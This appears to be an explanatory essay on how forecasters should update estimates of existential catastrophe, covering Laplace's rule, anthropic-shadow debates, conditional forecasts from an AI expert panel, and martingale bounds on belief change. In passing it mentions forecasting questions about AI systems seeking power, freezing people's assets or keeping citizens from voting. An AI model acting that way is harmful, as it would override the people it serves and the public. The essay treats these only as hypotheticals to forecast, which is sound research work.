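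According to AIHA, safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before anything has gone wrong. Existential risk researchers have much in common with them. The public may therefore be too reassured by near misses, while these researchers may notice every trigger and give too little credit to the safeguards that prevented disaster.

### Warning events and the response to them

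A warning event does real harm, though far less than a catastrophe. It is harder to mistake for a success than a near miss, so it is more likely to provoke a response. The forecaster then has to adjust her estimate twice, once for what the event reveals about the danger and once for what people do about it.

The event that raised the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 18% might also persuade governments to take precautions. If these reduce the chance of catastrophe in a fragile world from 34% to 18%, her estimate falls back to 10%, because she now gives each kind of world an even chance. If they cut the 34% to 10%, her estimate falls to 6%, lower than before the event. A frightening event can therefore be a good reason to lower an estimate, but in this example the precautions have to remove almost half of the danger in a fragile world just to bring the estimate back to 10%.

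As with Ord's 1 in 6, she should count only the part of the response that her original figure did not already assume. Immediately after the event, nobody knows what governments will do, so her estimate should include the response she thinks likely. She can revise it again when she sees whether the laws pass and the money arrives.

### Quiet years

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it occurs on the next trial at

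(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

By 2020, the world had gone 75 years without a nuclear war since the end of the Second World War. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 77, or 1.30%, for the following year. By 2026, 81 years had passed, and the chance is 1 in 83, or 1.20%. Six quiet years have lowered the estimate by about 7%.

The rule assumes that the hazard is unknown but the same every year, that what happens in one year does not affect the next, and that every hazard from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the forecaster sees any data. The last assumption is false for nuclear war, since nobody thinks a hazard of 90% a year was ever as plausible as one of 1%. It strongly affects the estimate but has little effect on how much the estimate changes. A common alternative uses the formula (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1), which gives 0.66% in 2020 and 0.61% in 2026. Both figures are about half of Laplace's, but the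 fall is again about 7%. The fall is smaller for a forecaster who starts with firm opinions. If they carry as much weight as a hundred years of data, she should reduce her estimate by only about 3%.

Laplace's assumptions, which give the 1 in 77 chance for a single year, imply a 57% chance of nuclear war within a hundred years. Applying 1 in 77 to every year gives 73%, which is too high because each further year without a war is evidence that the hazard is low. By 2026 the hundred-year figure is 55%. None of these figures deserves much trust as a forecast, because the rule uses nothing about nuclear weapons except a count of years. The figures also cover any nuclear war, and most nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes.

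The rule fails badly when the hazard is changing, because its estimate falls after every quiet year, even one in which a treaty collapsed or an arsenal doubled. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thinks the annual hazard of nuclear war is equally likely to stay at 1% or jump to 3%, for an average of 2%. The chance of six quiet years is 94.1% if it stays and 83.3% if it jumps. The ratio is 1.13 in favour of no change, and her average falls only to 1.94%. She would need about 113 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10. One well-informed account of how the nuclear powers now handle their weapons could easily change her estimate more than the whole period since 2020.

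Survival is even weaker evidence about the risk of existential catastrophe. If Ord's 1 in 6 came from a constant hazard of 0.182% a year, six years without a catastrophe would be only 1.1% more probable at that hazard than at double it. Humanity's survival to 2026 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the risk has doubled since 2020.

A quiet year can also be one without triggers, which gives no evidence about barriers. The forecaster in the earlier table who thought triggers rare would go from counting 2 triggers in 40 years to 2 in 41, and her estimate of annual risk would fall from 1.0% to 0.98%. Her estimate of a 20% chance that a trigger escalates would not change.

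### What survivors can learn from having survived

This reasoning treats survival as ordinary evidence, like a run of coin tosses. Some philosophers and scientists object that it can't be, because survival is the only outcome anyone could have observed. If humanity had died out in 1962, there would be no forecasters today to count the years since 1945. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect.

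Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrated it with a simple model. Suppose that an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a thousand such planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 with inhabitants, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors took that frequency as the true one, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows with the deadliness of the event, and is infinite for an event that nobody can survive.

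Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The shadow is the set of histories that nobody could look back on. They concluded that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that destroy their observers. Tegmark and Bostrom had already applied similar reasoning, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, to disasters that would destroy the Earth or even the observable universe. They did not accept that four billion years of life on Earth show such disasters to be rare, and used the times at which habitable planets form to look for a bound that would avoid the selection effect.

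*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) is the most thorough reply. Thomas accepts that survivors tend to find unusually few eruptions in their past, but survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They consider whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11, as their record suggests, or 5.5 times higher, at 1 in 2.

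| Evidence | Ratio | Which rate it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | about 280 to 1 | 1 in 11 |
| Given survival, the record holds one eruption | about 3.9 to 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Both together | about 72 to 1 | 1 in 11 |

The middle row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. It is real, but the top row outweighs it. The net ratio of 72 to 1 is exactly what the inhabitants would get by counting the eruptions if the eruptions were harmless.

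Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. An eruption could never have prevented her existence, so no selection effect applies to her, and she should take the record at face value. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence about volcanoes. Thomas sees no reason why learning "I am the human" rather than "I am the Martian" should change what either believes about eruptions.

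*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same conclusion through Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and each player picks one at random. Over two rounds, players who keep the same gun survive about half the time, and players who switch survive about once in a thousand. A player who survives the first round should therefore keep his gun, and he would have no reason to if survival taught him nothing about it. The essay professes extreme uncertainty, since many able people accept the shadow. It can make the argument for the shadow work only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that we should regard ourselves as a random sample of observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. It is hard to explain why that sample is the right one. Thomas also expects disagreement over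 what a person should believe before knowing who or where he is, though he denies that ordinary reasoning about chances has to wait for an answer.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Anyone who thought survival was no evidence about the risk should be willing to swap guns, but few people would be.

For natural risks, it makes little difference who is right. The calculation that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They based its bound of 1 in 870,000 a year on the two million years since the origin of the genus *Homo*. Using only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, they conclude that the rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

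They then tested whether a selection effect could undermine these bounds. A species may need a long time to develop language or science, so any species able to study its fossil record would find a long one. They modelled this in four ways. If the step to language or science happens by chance at a steady rate, correcting for the effect raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. If extinction were common, the few species that became observers would mostly have done so early, and so would have a short past. For example, if species typically last 1,000 years and the step normally takes a million, those that become observers would typically do so after only about 1,000 years. Humans have a past of 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

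The bounds fail only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. Thomas thinks that even this case needs no correction, because their adjustment assumes that humans became observers and so discards the evidence in that fact. The natural risk is very low on either view. Neither view helps estimate the risk from engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because humanity has no similarly long record of surviving them.

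For catastrophes that leave most people alive, the dispute hardly matters. In Ćirković's model, the observed frequency can understate the true one by a factor of at most one divided by the chance that observers survive. If a disaster kills 10% of humanity and each person has a 90% chance of surviving, even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow should raise the observed frequency by at most 11%. For a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, the limit would be a factor of two. A forecaster who worries about selection effects can therefore rely more on the record of wars, epidemics and accidents that most people survived. She can also ignore the dispute when estimating what has changed since 2020, because it concerns how much we can learn from our survival, and six years of survival are very weak evidence even at face value.

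### Weak and strong evidence

Many of the ratios in these examples are close to 1, which means the evidence is weak. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. They told 500 people that a computer had chosen one of two decks of cards, with equal probability. Both decks contained diamonds and spades, but in opposite proportions. Each participant saw one card, stated the chance that it came from each deck, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The card was weak evidence when each deck had nearly equal numbers of diamonds and spades, and strong evidence when one deck was almost all diamonds.

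Participants treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was and gave strong evidence too little weight. They switched from one error to the other where a card should have moved them from 50% to 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The researchers fitted a curve to the results, measuring the strength of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

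The table shows how a typical participant would misread several ratios, according to this curve. The last two columns apply the true and perceived ratios to a forecaster's starting estimate of 10%. That is an extrapolation, because everyone in the experiment started at 50%.

| True ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct new estimate | Estimate with the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
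| 1.1 | 1.16 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 52.6% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 69.0% | 45.7% |

A forecaster's error in responding to any one piece of weak news is tiny. It becomes serious only when the news arrives every day and mostly points the same way, as it does for someone who follows reports of danger. One piece of strong evidence is enough to produce a large error. A forecaster who learns something that should raise her estimate from 10% to more than 50% may stop at 37% and believe she has been suitably cautious.

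A card game for small stakes may be a poor guide to serious forecasting, so Augenblick and colleagues also examined more than five million transactions on a sports-betting market and more than four million daily prices of options on the American stock market. They couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time remaining as a stand-in, since today's news is usually much more informative about share prices tomorrow than about prices in three months. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved about as much as they should have or too little. Market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less clean than the experiment, but both show the same pattern. Forecasts of existential catastrophe concern outcomes much further away than any option's expiry, so if the pattern holds,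 the usual mistake with everyday news is likely to be overreacting.

The errors were smaller among participants who did well on a short test of careful reasoning, and they shrank with practice. In another part of the experiment, participants could pay to see cards before answering. They bought too many cards when the cards were weak evidence and too few when they were strong evidence. A forecaster who follows the headlines every day but doesn't read the occasional accident investigation would make the same mistake.

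## Planning updates in advance and checking them afterwards

To avoid overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news, a forecaster can choose the size of an update before the news arrives. She can write down what her estimate will be if a named event happens and what it will be if it doesn't. These are called conditional forecasts. It is easier to judge how surprising an event would be before it has happened and frightened people or come to seem inevitable. She can later compare her reaction with the figures she wrote down.

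### Conditional forecasts from an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains a recent set of such forecasts. They come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

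| Global catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Suppose a forecaster adopts the figures for 2100 as her own. She gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, ignoring anything in between. Her overall estimate is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. This commits her to moving to 10% if progress turns out to be rapid and to 2% if it turns out to be slow. Before 2030 she will learn only part of the answer, but she can already calculate how far partial evidence should move her. Each rise of ten percentage points in her probability of rapid progress adds 0.8 points to her estimate of catastrophe. If an impressive new model raises her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 30%, her estimate of catastrophe should rise from 4% to 4.4%.

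A forecaster needs to define the event as exactly as the outcome. Another LEAP question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had planned to update when "governments start to intervene" would have had to decide afterwards whether the suspension counted.

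If progress is rapid, the panel's median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. The panel also gives a roughly 25% chance that, under rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

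The forecasts of cybercrime are the easiest to check, because the FBI reports a figure for losses, which was nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Losses reported to the FBI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These figures also show that a condition can be a sign of an outcome without causing it. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, which can't affect losses in 2026, yet the forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion between scenarios. Presumably the experts think a world heading for rapid progress will already have more capable AI, or weaker defences, this year.

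The same may be true of the catastrophe figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies are equally likely to be racing one another or proceeding carefully. Rapid progress has a 40% chance if they are racing and a 10% chance if they are careful. The risk of catastrophe in each case is:

| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are racing | 4.4% | 12% |
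| Companies are careful | 0.4% | 2% |

A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid should think it 80% likely that the companies were racing, which puts her estimate of the risk at 10%. If she learns that progress was slow, she should think it 40% likely that they were racing, which puts her estimate at 2%. These are the panel's figures, and the two estimates differ by eight percentage points. If a government could set the speed of progress without changing how the companies behave, the risk would average 7% with rapid progress and 2.4% with slow progress, a difference of only 4.6 points. The other 3.4 points arise because rapid progress is a sign that the companies were racing.

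This distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, but not to a forecaster who only wants to know what to believe when she sees rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The panellists' written reasons suggest that some of the effect is causal, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

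### Why a panel's medians need not fit together

A single forecaster's conditional estimates must average to their overall estimate, but a panel's median estimates don't have to, as a hypothetical panel of three shows.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 50% | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Second panellist | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
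| Third panellist | 80% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

Each panellist's forecasts are consistent, but combining the first three medians gives 6%, more than double the median overall risk. This happens because the medians in different columns can belong to different people, and because the calculation ignores the fact that the panellist most worried about rapid progress also gives it the highest probability. A mismatch between LEAP's unconditional median and its conditional ones therefore doesn't show that the experts made a mistake.

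LEAP also doesn't provide the probability that such a calculation needs. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the panel, objected to treating this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute changed its wording. An expert could be sure that progress won't be rapid and still be certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid". That expert would give nearly the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it.

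### Choosing which events to plan for

A forecaster can't write a conditional forecast for everything that might happen, so she has to choose the events she would learn most from. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding them in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, then named events along the way that would greatly change that probability. A conditional tree arranges such events as branching points, each with a number for how much more or less likely it makes what follows.

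The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. They asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts, then ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change her forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. One event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would raise her forecast to 50%. Another has a 40% chance of happening and would raise it only to 15%, but if it doesn't happen, her forecast will fall to 6.7%. On average, the first question will change her forecast by 0.08 percentage points and the second by 4, so the second is fifty times as useful by this measure.

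McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. The second most informative was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election.

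Even so, the superforecasters expected the answer to the best question to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, and the answer to the second-best about 4%. The best question from the websites would remove less than 0.3%. If these judgements are right, a forecaster will learn rather little from any single event, even a well-chosen one. But the judgements are shaky, because they came from eight people, who made some of them in under a minute.

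People who disagree about the level of risk tend to find different news informative. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, which describes a project with worried and sceptical forecasters, reports that the worried group would learn most from research on whether AI systems share human aims. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many advances in capability would change neither group's estimates much. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, suggests borrowing another forecaster's probability tree and filling in one's own probabilities. If two people do this before the news comes, they can find out whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would imply about the risk.

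### Today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's

The forecaster who is at 4% and expects to end at either 10% or 2% is following a general rule. Let C be the catastrophe and E an event that may happen first. The law of total probability divides the chance of C between the futures with E and the futures without it:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

Once she knows whether E has happened, her estimate will be one of the two conditional probabilities on the right. The right-hand side is the average of the estimates she might hold tomorrow, weighted by the probability she gives each, and the left-hand side is her estimate today. The same argument works for any number of possible outcomes and, applied repeatedly, for any future date. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, so the rule is known as the martingale condition. The condition assumes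 she expects to keep following Bayes' rule. If she expects to panic or to forget what she has learned, her future estimates may not average to her present one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that this limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Suppose the forecaster's estimate is 1%, and she gives a probability *q* to its ever reaching 2%. In the futures where it does, catastrophe then has a 2% chance, so those futures contribute *q* × 2% to her estimate today. The other futures contribute at least zero, so *q* × 2% is at most 1%, and *q* is at most 50%. By the same reasoning, the chance that her estimate will ever be ten times as high is at most 10%, and the chance that it will ever be *x* times as high is at most 1/*x*.

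The bound is most demanding for people with very low estimates. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in five million can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 0.2%. Suppose a sceptic would move to 2% if a leading scientific journal published the case for worrying, and thinks there is a 10% chance that one will. That possibility alone contributes 0.2% to his estimate, so he can't consistently say 0.1% today. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. A forecaster at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

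The bound is looser for larger starting estimates. When Ord put the risk from AI at 10% in 2020, he could have given up to a 50% chance that his estimate would one day reach 20%. If a forecaster started with his figure and has since doubled it, that does not by itself show that she reasoned badly at either date.

### When a predictable change is rational

Gregory Lewis argues that the martingale condition restricts only the average of a forecaster's possible updates, so she can sometimes predict the direction of the next one. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result, will probably become more confident. Her confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, which makes the average change zero. Lewis was replying to the common idea that a good forecaster can't predict the direction of her next update. Eliezer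 Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks a sane person's beliefs should wander at random, and has complained of spending his life watching others update slowly in directions he found excruciatingly predictable.

Forecasts with a fixed deadline behave this way. If the yearly risk is constant and gives Ord's 1 in 6 over a hundred years, a forecast to 2120 has a 99.8% chance of falling by about 0.15 percentage points in the first year and a 0.2% chance of jumping to 100%. The forecaster can be almost certain that next year's figure will be lower, but she would be wrong to lower this year's figure in anticipation, because the small chance of a large rise offsets the likely small fall.

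LEAP's forecasts of smaller disasters provide an example with larger movements. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. If such an event does happen by then, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. A forecaster who held all three beliefs should lower her 62% to 55% if nothing has happened by 2031, and to 45% if nothing has happened by 2035. Both reductions follow from her original forecast, though someone who saw only the 62%, 55% and 45% might mistake them for admissions of error.

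Lewis shows that forecasts can move predictably even without a deadline. Early in 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning that year's French presidential election. A forecaster who believed this should have expected the next poll or scandal to favour him more often than not. She might have seen a two-thirds chance of her forecast rising to 63% and a one-third chance of it falling to 54%, so the average, weighted by those chances, was still 60%. If Macron was going to win, her record would probably show many small rises.

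By this reasoning, someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect reassuring news. Carlsmith considers it a warning sign if such a person keeps getting more worried, but he makes an exception for a danger that depends on something likely happening first. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. The risk today is 4%, with an 80% chance of rising to 5% when the technology arrives and a 20% chance of falling to zero if it doesn't. The forecaster can therefore expect to become more worried even though she thinks a catastrophe unlikely.

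This pattern depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. If tests could show that the technology was safe before anyone knew whether it would be built, her estimate would probably fall first. The expected rise is also only one percentage point, so the technology's arrival would not explain an estimate of 20%.

Lewis is right that steady movement in one direction does not prove poor reasoning. This may not fully answer Yudkowsky, who was writing about forecasts of AI progress and may have meant only that forecasters should have seen those advances coming. One reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that people who react too slowly also produce steady trends, so such a trend can still be mild evidence against a forecaster. He guessed a likelihood ratio of about 2, but admitted he had made the number up.

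A forecaster can tell the two apart by checking her calibration over many questions. If she is too slow, events to which she gives 80% will happen more than 80% of the time, and the gap will widen in her later forecasts on each question. Being ahead of the crowd is much weaker evidence of skill. Suppose that a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, a bolder forecaster gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. The crowd will move towards him on nine of the ten questions. Yet his average squared error is 0.098 and the crowd's is 0.090, because his larger error on the tenth event outweighs his smaller errors on the other nine.

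### How much an estimate should move in total

The total amount a forecast moves is more revealing than the direction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They show that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

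The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief moves from *p* to *p*′, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The martingale condition makes the average of *p*′ equal to *p*, so the right-hand side averages to zero.

If the forecaster will eventually learn the answer, her uncertainty will end at zero, so her expected movement over the whole life of the question is *p*(1 − *p*). For a belief of 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the answer arrives all at once, she has a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, a movement of 0.9² = 0.81, and a 90% chance of dropping to zero, a movement of 0.1² = 0.01. The average is 0.09. If the evidence arrives in many small pieces, the individual paths look different, but the average movement is the same.

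A forecaster who goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10% has made four changes of 0.2. Each is 0.04 when squared, so they total 0.16. That is nearly twice her budget of 0.09, although she is as uncertain as she was at the start.

This is suspicious, but the budget is an average, and some rational sequences of forecasts exceed it. Movement can't be negative, so the chance that a rational forecaster's total movement ever reaches twenty times the budget is at most 1 in 20. For a belief that starts at 10%, that total is 1.8, or 45 moves between 10% and 30%. Augenblick and Rabin also derive tighter limits. For a belief that starts at 50%, they lower the limit on total movement from 5 to 2.69, and then to 2.07.

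Carlsmith's bounds give a stricter test of this particular path. The chance of ever going from 10% to 30% is at most one in three. On the way back, the probability of avoiding catastrophe rises from 70% to 90%, and the chance of that is at most seven in nine. The chance of completing both round trips is therefore at most 6.7%, and a third would bring it below 2%. A forecaster who often swings like this should suspect that her mood, or whatever she last read, is moving the number. (The calculation is fair only if somebody was already watching for such swings. Anyone who searches enough forecasts will find a few strange paths.)

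Too little movement is even harder to prove. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single path of very small changes can never prove that a forecaster is irrational. In the forecast to 2120, if the century passes safely, the hundred yearly falls add up to a movement of about 0.0003, compared with an expected 0.139. Nearly all of the expected movement comes from futures where the catastrophe happens and the estimate jumps to 100%. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be there to record the jump, so every surviving forecaster will seem to have moved too little.

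The test is much more powerful over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to nearly 300 geopolitical questions that over three thousand forecasters answered between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. We would expect people who overreact to news or forget what they already knew to move too much, and people who ignore news or favour their first impression to move too little. The researchers advise using their main statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. The expected movement for a question that starts at 10% and resolves is 0.09, so a forecaster would need more than thirty such questions. She can get that many from short-range forecasts, but not from forecasts of existential catastrophes.

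### Small and frequent updates

A forecaster can estimate how many updates to expect by dividing the budget by the square of a typical update. Kwa used this in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* to argue that a forecaster who often thinks about the risk from AI should expect her estimate to change most weeks. The table assumes that every update is the same size, that each is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate, and that they continue until she is certain.

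| Size of each update | Expected number, starting at 50% | Expected number, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,500 | 900 |
| 5 percentage points | 100 | 36 |
| 10 percentage points | 25 | 9 |

If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, someone who starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time will make nearly five updates a week, and someone who starts at 10% will make nearly two.

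Another forum user, Lawrence, objected that an expected number can be far from a typical one. Starting from 1%, the average is 99 updates, but half the time the first update takes the estimate to zero and ends the sequence. He added that a few large updates can replace many small ones, as the table shows. In his extreme example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe will strike without warning in the next ten years. Her estimate should change by about a tenth of a point most weeks, and by more than one point only if the catastrophe happens. Other readers doubted that news about AI resembles a random walk, because it tends to come in bursts.

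Kwa replied that the argument still holds if changes come partly in bursts. The American stock market has occasional violent weeks, but it also moves by 1% in many ordinary ones. He and Lawrence then agreed on a joint statement that some reasonable models, but not all, imply frequent one-point updates. They advised against trying to make such updates, because fixating on individual news articles is a poor way to forecast.

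The answer probably depends on the risk. Nuclear war could begin with little warning, and most weeks provide almost no evidence about it, so it is close to Lawrence's example. AI is closer to Kwa's, because every new system and every safety test provides evidence. A forecaster therefore probably needs to update the AI estimate more often than the nuclear one.

The best evidence on how accurate forecasters behave comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 515 people's forecasts on 481 questions in a geopolitical tournament from 2011 to 2015. To avoid circular results, the study measured each person's habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. It scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

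| Typical updates | Average error score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, working in teams, made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

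Atanasov and colleagues found that making everyone's updates smaller would have reduced accuracy. When they recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, the final scores were up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%. People who moved in small steps were more accurate mainly because they had started closer to the truth and had less to correct. Those who updated often were no more accurate than others at the start, but they improved as they took in more information.

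Atanasov and colleagues also applied Augenblick and Rabin's measure and found that forecasts moved too much on average, except among people who made small updates. This seems to conflict with the finding that most participants would have done better with slightly larger updates. Both could be true if people change their forecasts too much in response to things that don't matter, but still move less overall than the evidence warrants.

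An hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating improved accuracy by roughly 8–10%. It also reduced the average size of updates by 12%, although it included no instruction to make them smaller. Forecasters who re-entered an unchanged number more often did somewhat worse, so confirming an old estimate does not replace reconsidering it.

The typical question in the tournament lasted less than three months, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where sudden large changes are common. It is therefore uncertain how far their results apply to a forecast for the whole century. The most useful lesson may be that a forecaster can't make up for a badly considered starting estimate by adjusting it slightly every week.

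### When the reaction differs from the plan

A conditional forecast is useful only if someone checks it later. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks anyone to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and that chance conditional on four of the most informative events. LEAP has already asked its panel some questions a second time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had about nine months earlier. To judge whether they updated too much or too little, one would need to know how much they had said beforehand that the intervening news would change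 their forecasts.

Researchers can also score forecasters before the outcome is known. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) favours reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives quick feedback on questions that nobody can resolve for decades. But a group can agree and be wrong, so a good score is not evidence that a catastrophe is as likely as the group believes.

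In 2021, Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and gave a 65% chance that AI of the relevant kind would exist by then. Together these implied that, on seeing such systems, he would be about 92% sure that things would turn out well. He has described realising that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own bound, he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance in 2021.

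He had also expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was surprised when he used the new ones. Early in 2023 he read about 25 artificial characters who lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party. He then found it more plausible that he was living in a simulation himself, although a year earlier he would have confidently predicted such an experiment. He had learned almost nothing new, but a possibility he had accepted in the abstract had become vivid.

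His remedy is to imagine the event in detail while writing the conditional forecast. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next major AI model will be frighteningly capable. A forecaster who considers this only in the abstract might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the model is that capable and 10% if it isn't, for an overall estimate of 18%. If she would raise the 20% to 50% after using such a model, and would still say 50% on reflection, her overall estimate today should be 42%.

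It is hard for a forecaster to know whether to trust her present judgement or the one she expects to have later. A nervous flyer, for example, knows that a crash will seem much more likely to him once he is on the plane, but that is no reason to think flying more dangerous today. Carlsmith grants this and calls the choice a matter of judgement. He generally trusts his future self, who will have more information, even when that self turns out to be less afraid.

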